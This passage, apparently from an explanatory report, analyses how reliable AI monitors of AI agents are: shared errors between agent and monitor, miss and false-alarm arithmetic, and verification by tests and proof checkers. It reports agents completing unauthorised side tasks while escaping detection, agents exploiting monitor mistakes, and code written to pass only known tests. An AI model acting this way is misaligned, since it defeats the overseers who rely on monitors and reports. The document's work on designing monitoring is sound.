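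When Jin and colleagues hid the original wrong answer and had the model answer the question again, it still repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Only about 8% of these attempts were right when rescored. The judge therefore often had trouble with the image itself, and seeing the earlier answer wasn't the main cause.

Asking a narrower question worked better. In a method called MirageCheck, the model first answers again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, the model writes a question about the visual detail that would decide between them. A fresh copy of the model answers that question from the image without seeing either earlier answer, and the model then picks the answer that this observation supports. Across the five sets of questions, MirageCheck reduced acceptance of wrong answers from about 73% to 40%, but it also reduced acceptance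 of right answers from about 84% to 62%. The gap between these rates doubled from 11 to 22 points, but the judges remained unreliable.

These figures probably overstate the problem for stronger models and easier material. All six models are small. Jin and colleagues also tested five of them on general images, and those five accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on medical images. Checking an answer about a medical image may take nearly as much work as answering the question, which would remove the judge's usual advantage. The own-error effect is still a reason for caution about using a second copy of an agent as its monitor.

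### Different companies, similar errors

Using a different model as the monitor should help, but different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, average | If models picked wrong options at random |
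|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 2 points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered more than company on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. As models improve, using a monitor from a different company may therefore protect less against shared errors.

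The random baseline makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who made their mistakes independently would also agree more often than chance. Some apparent errors could also be faults in the answer key, on which accurate models would agree. But an error that both models make is still a problem for monitoring, whatever makes it tempting.

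Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors distort evaluations. They used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A judge that sees a worked solution could do better, since it might detect a flaw in reasoning that it wouldn't have produced itself.

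### How many bad actions get through

Shared errors matter because a monitor is useful only when the agent fails. The share of all actions that are bad and get past the monitor is:

agent's failure rate × monitor's miss rate on those failures

In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 200 of which are bad. A monitor missed 10% of bad actions on a standard test, so the developer expects 20 to get through. But the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses 35% of the bad actions this agent takes, so 70 get through. The monitor still stops 130 bad actions, but 3.5 times as many get through as the developer expected.

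METR's catch rates are close to the figure a developer needs, because they count only runs in which the agent completed the side task. In *BrowseSafe++*, models flagged injections they had followed nearly as often as they flagged attacked pages in general. An agent and its monitor therefore don't always fail together, and developers have to measure how often they do for each pair.

The same reasoning applies to adding a second monitor. If two monitors each miss 20% of an agent's bad actions and their misses are independent, both will miss 4%. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, both will miss 10%. A third monitor that misses nearly all the same actions could cost as much as the second and stop almost nothing more.

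The formula also shows why the number of alarms is a poor measure of an agent's behavior. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misconduct. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's bad actions and 40% of another's, the second will receive half as many correct flags even if both misbehave equally often. Since Astra is harder to monitor, the lower count alone doesn't show that its behavior improved. OpenAI's other alignment tests, which also favor Astra, are therefore useful.

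Training an agent against its monitor's verdicts can also raise the monitor's miss rate, because the agent can learn to exploit the monitor's mistakes, as happens with reward models.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

The formula covers only bad actions that get through. A monitor also has to raise few enough false alarms that people can act on its flags. Suppose it has a recall of 96.5% and a false-positive rate of 14.3%, which are GPT-6 Astra's rates on the HTML pages in *BrowseSafe++*. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, a million pages will include 1,000 attacked pages and 999,000 clean ones. The monitor will correctly flag 965 attacked pages and wrongly flag about 142,900 clean ones, so only about one flag in 150 will be correct.

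The next table shows how this changes with the monitor's error rates.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Clean pages flagged | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 14.3% | 965 | 142,900 | 1 in 149 |
| 100% | 14.3% | 1,000 | 142,900 | 1 in 144 |
| 96.5% | 1.4% | 965 | 14,000 | 1 in 16 |
| 96.5% | 0.1% | 965 | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

Catching every attack would barely change the share of the monitor's flags that are real, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would greatly improve it. For half of the flags to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one clean page in 1,000. On a benchmark with equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, about 87% of the same monitor's flags would be real, so the problem would be easy to miss.

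The monitor would still be informative. It would let about 856,000 pages through, of which 35 would contain attacks. That is about one in 24,000, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. Whether this justifies the false alarms depends on what happens to flagged pages. Blocking a seventh of all clean pages would make most web agents unusable, but sending flagged pages to a second check might be practical.

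If the second check had the same error rates and made its errors independently, about one in 23 of the pages that both flagged would contain a real attack. The second check would also let through about 34 more attacks. If both checks tended to flag the same harmless pages, the second would remove fewer false alarms.

METR's 5% false-alarm threshold would cause similar difficulties if misconduct were rare. If one run in 1,000 included an unauthorised side task, and monitors reading GPT-5's reasoning caught 80% of these, only about one alarm in 63 would be real. Without access to the reasoning, about one in 97 would be. A developer could review the most suspicious runs first, but would miss more of the subtler cases.

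### When it is reasonable to rely on a monitor

These results support relying on model monitors under fairly specific conditions. The monitor should work in a separate context, because models in *Self-Attribution Bias* rated patches less accurately when grading their own earlier turn. The agent also shouldn't be able to argue with the monitor after a verdict. But the repeated errors in *Verification Mirage* show that a separate context isn't enough if the agent and the monitor are the same model.

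A different model, preferably from another company, is a better default monitor than a copy of the agent. Capability also matters. METR found that more capable monitors caught more side tasks, while more capable agents escaped detection more often, so a weak monitor from another company could miss more than a copy of a strong agent. Using the same model also has an advantage, according to Anwar and colleagues, because it has no information gap when predicting what its own reasoning will lead to. The best choice is the monitor, or combination of monitors, that misses the fewest of the agent's actual failures at a tolerable false-positive rate.

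To measure that miss rate, developers need to find failures among the actions the monitor did not flag. They can have people inspect a random sample of those actions, though if failures are rare, a small sample may contain none. They can also use planted tasks in which they already know what counts as misconduct, as METR did. They should repeat these measurements whenever the agent or monitor changes, as the difference between Sol and Astra shows. They should also measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

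A monitor also has to be running to be useful. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said that its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the unauthorised agent activity in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the system wasn't running at the time. OpenAI later began monitoring all uses of Astra in which the model can operate tools. In the company's internal system, an alarm can summon a person who can stop the agent.

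Where possible, the final decision should rest on a check that persuasive text can't influence. In the Beppu example, a short program could have compared the date the agent selected with the date the user asked for, without reading the agent's reasoning. Software tests similarly run the code and compare its output with the expected result. But they cover only the cases their writers thought of, and an agent with access to the tests may write code that works only for them. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues therefore showed the agent two tests and hid a third.

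Proof checkers such as Lean give a stronger guarantee for mathematics and some software. They accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a confident argument for one of the false theorems in *BrokenMath* would fail. But if a model translates a user's question into the wrong formal statement, the checker can accept a valid proof of something the user never asked. A person or another model still has to compare the formal statement with the question, which is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.
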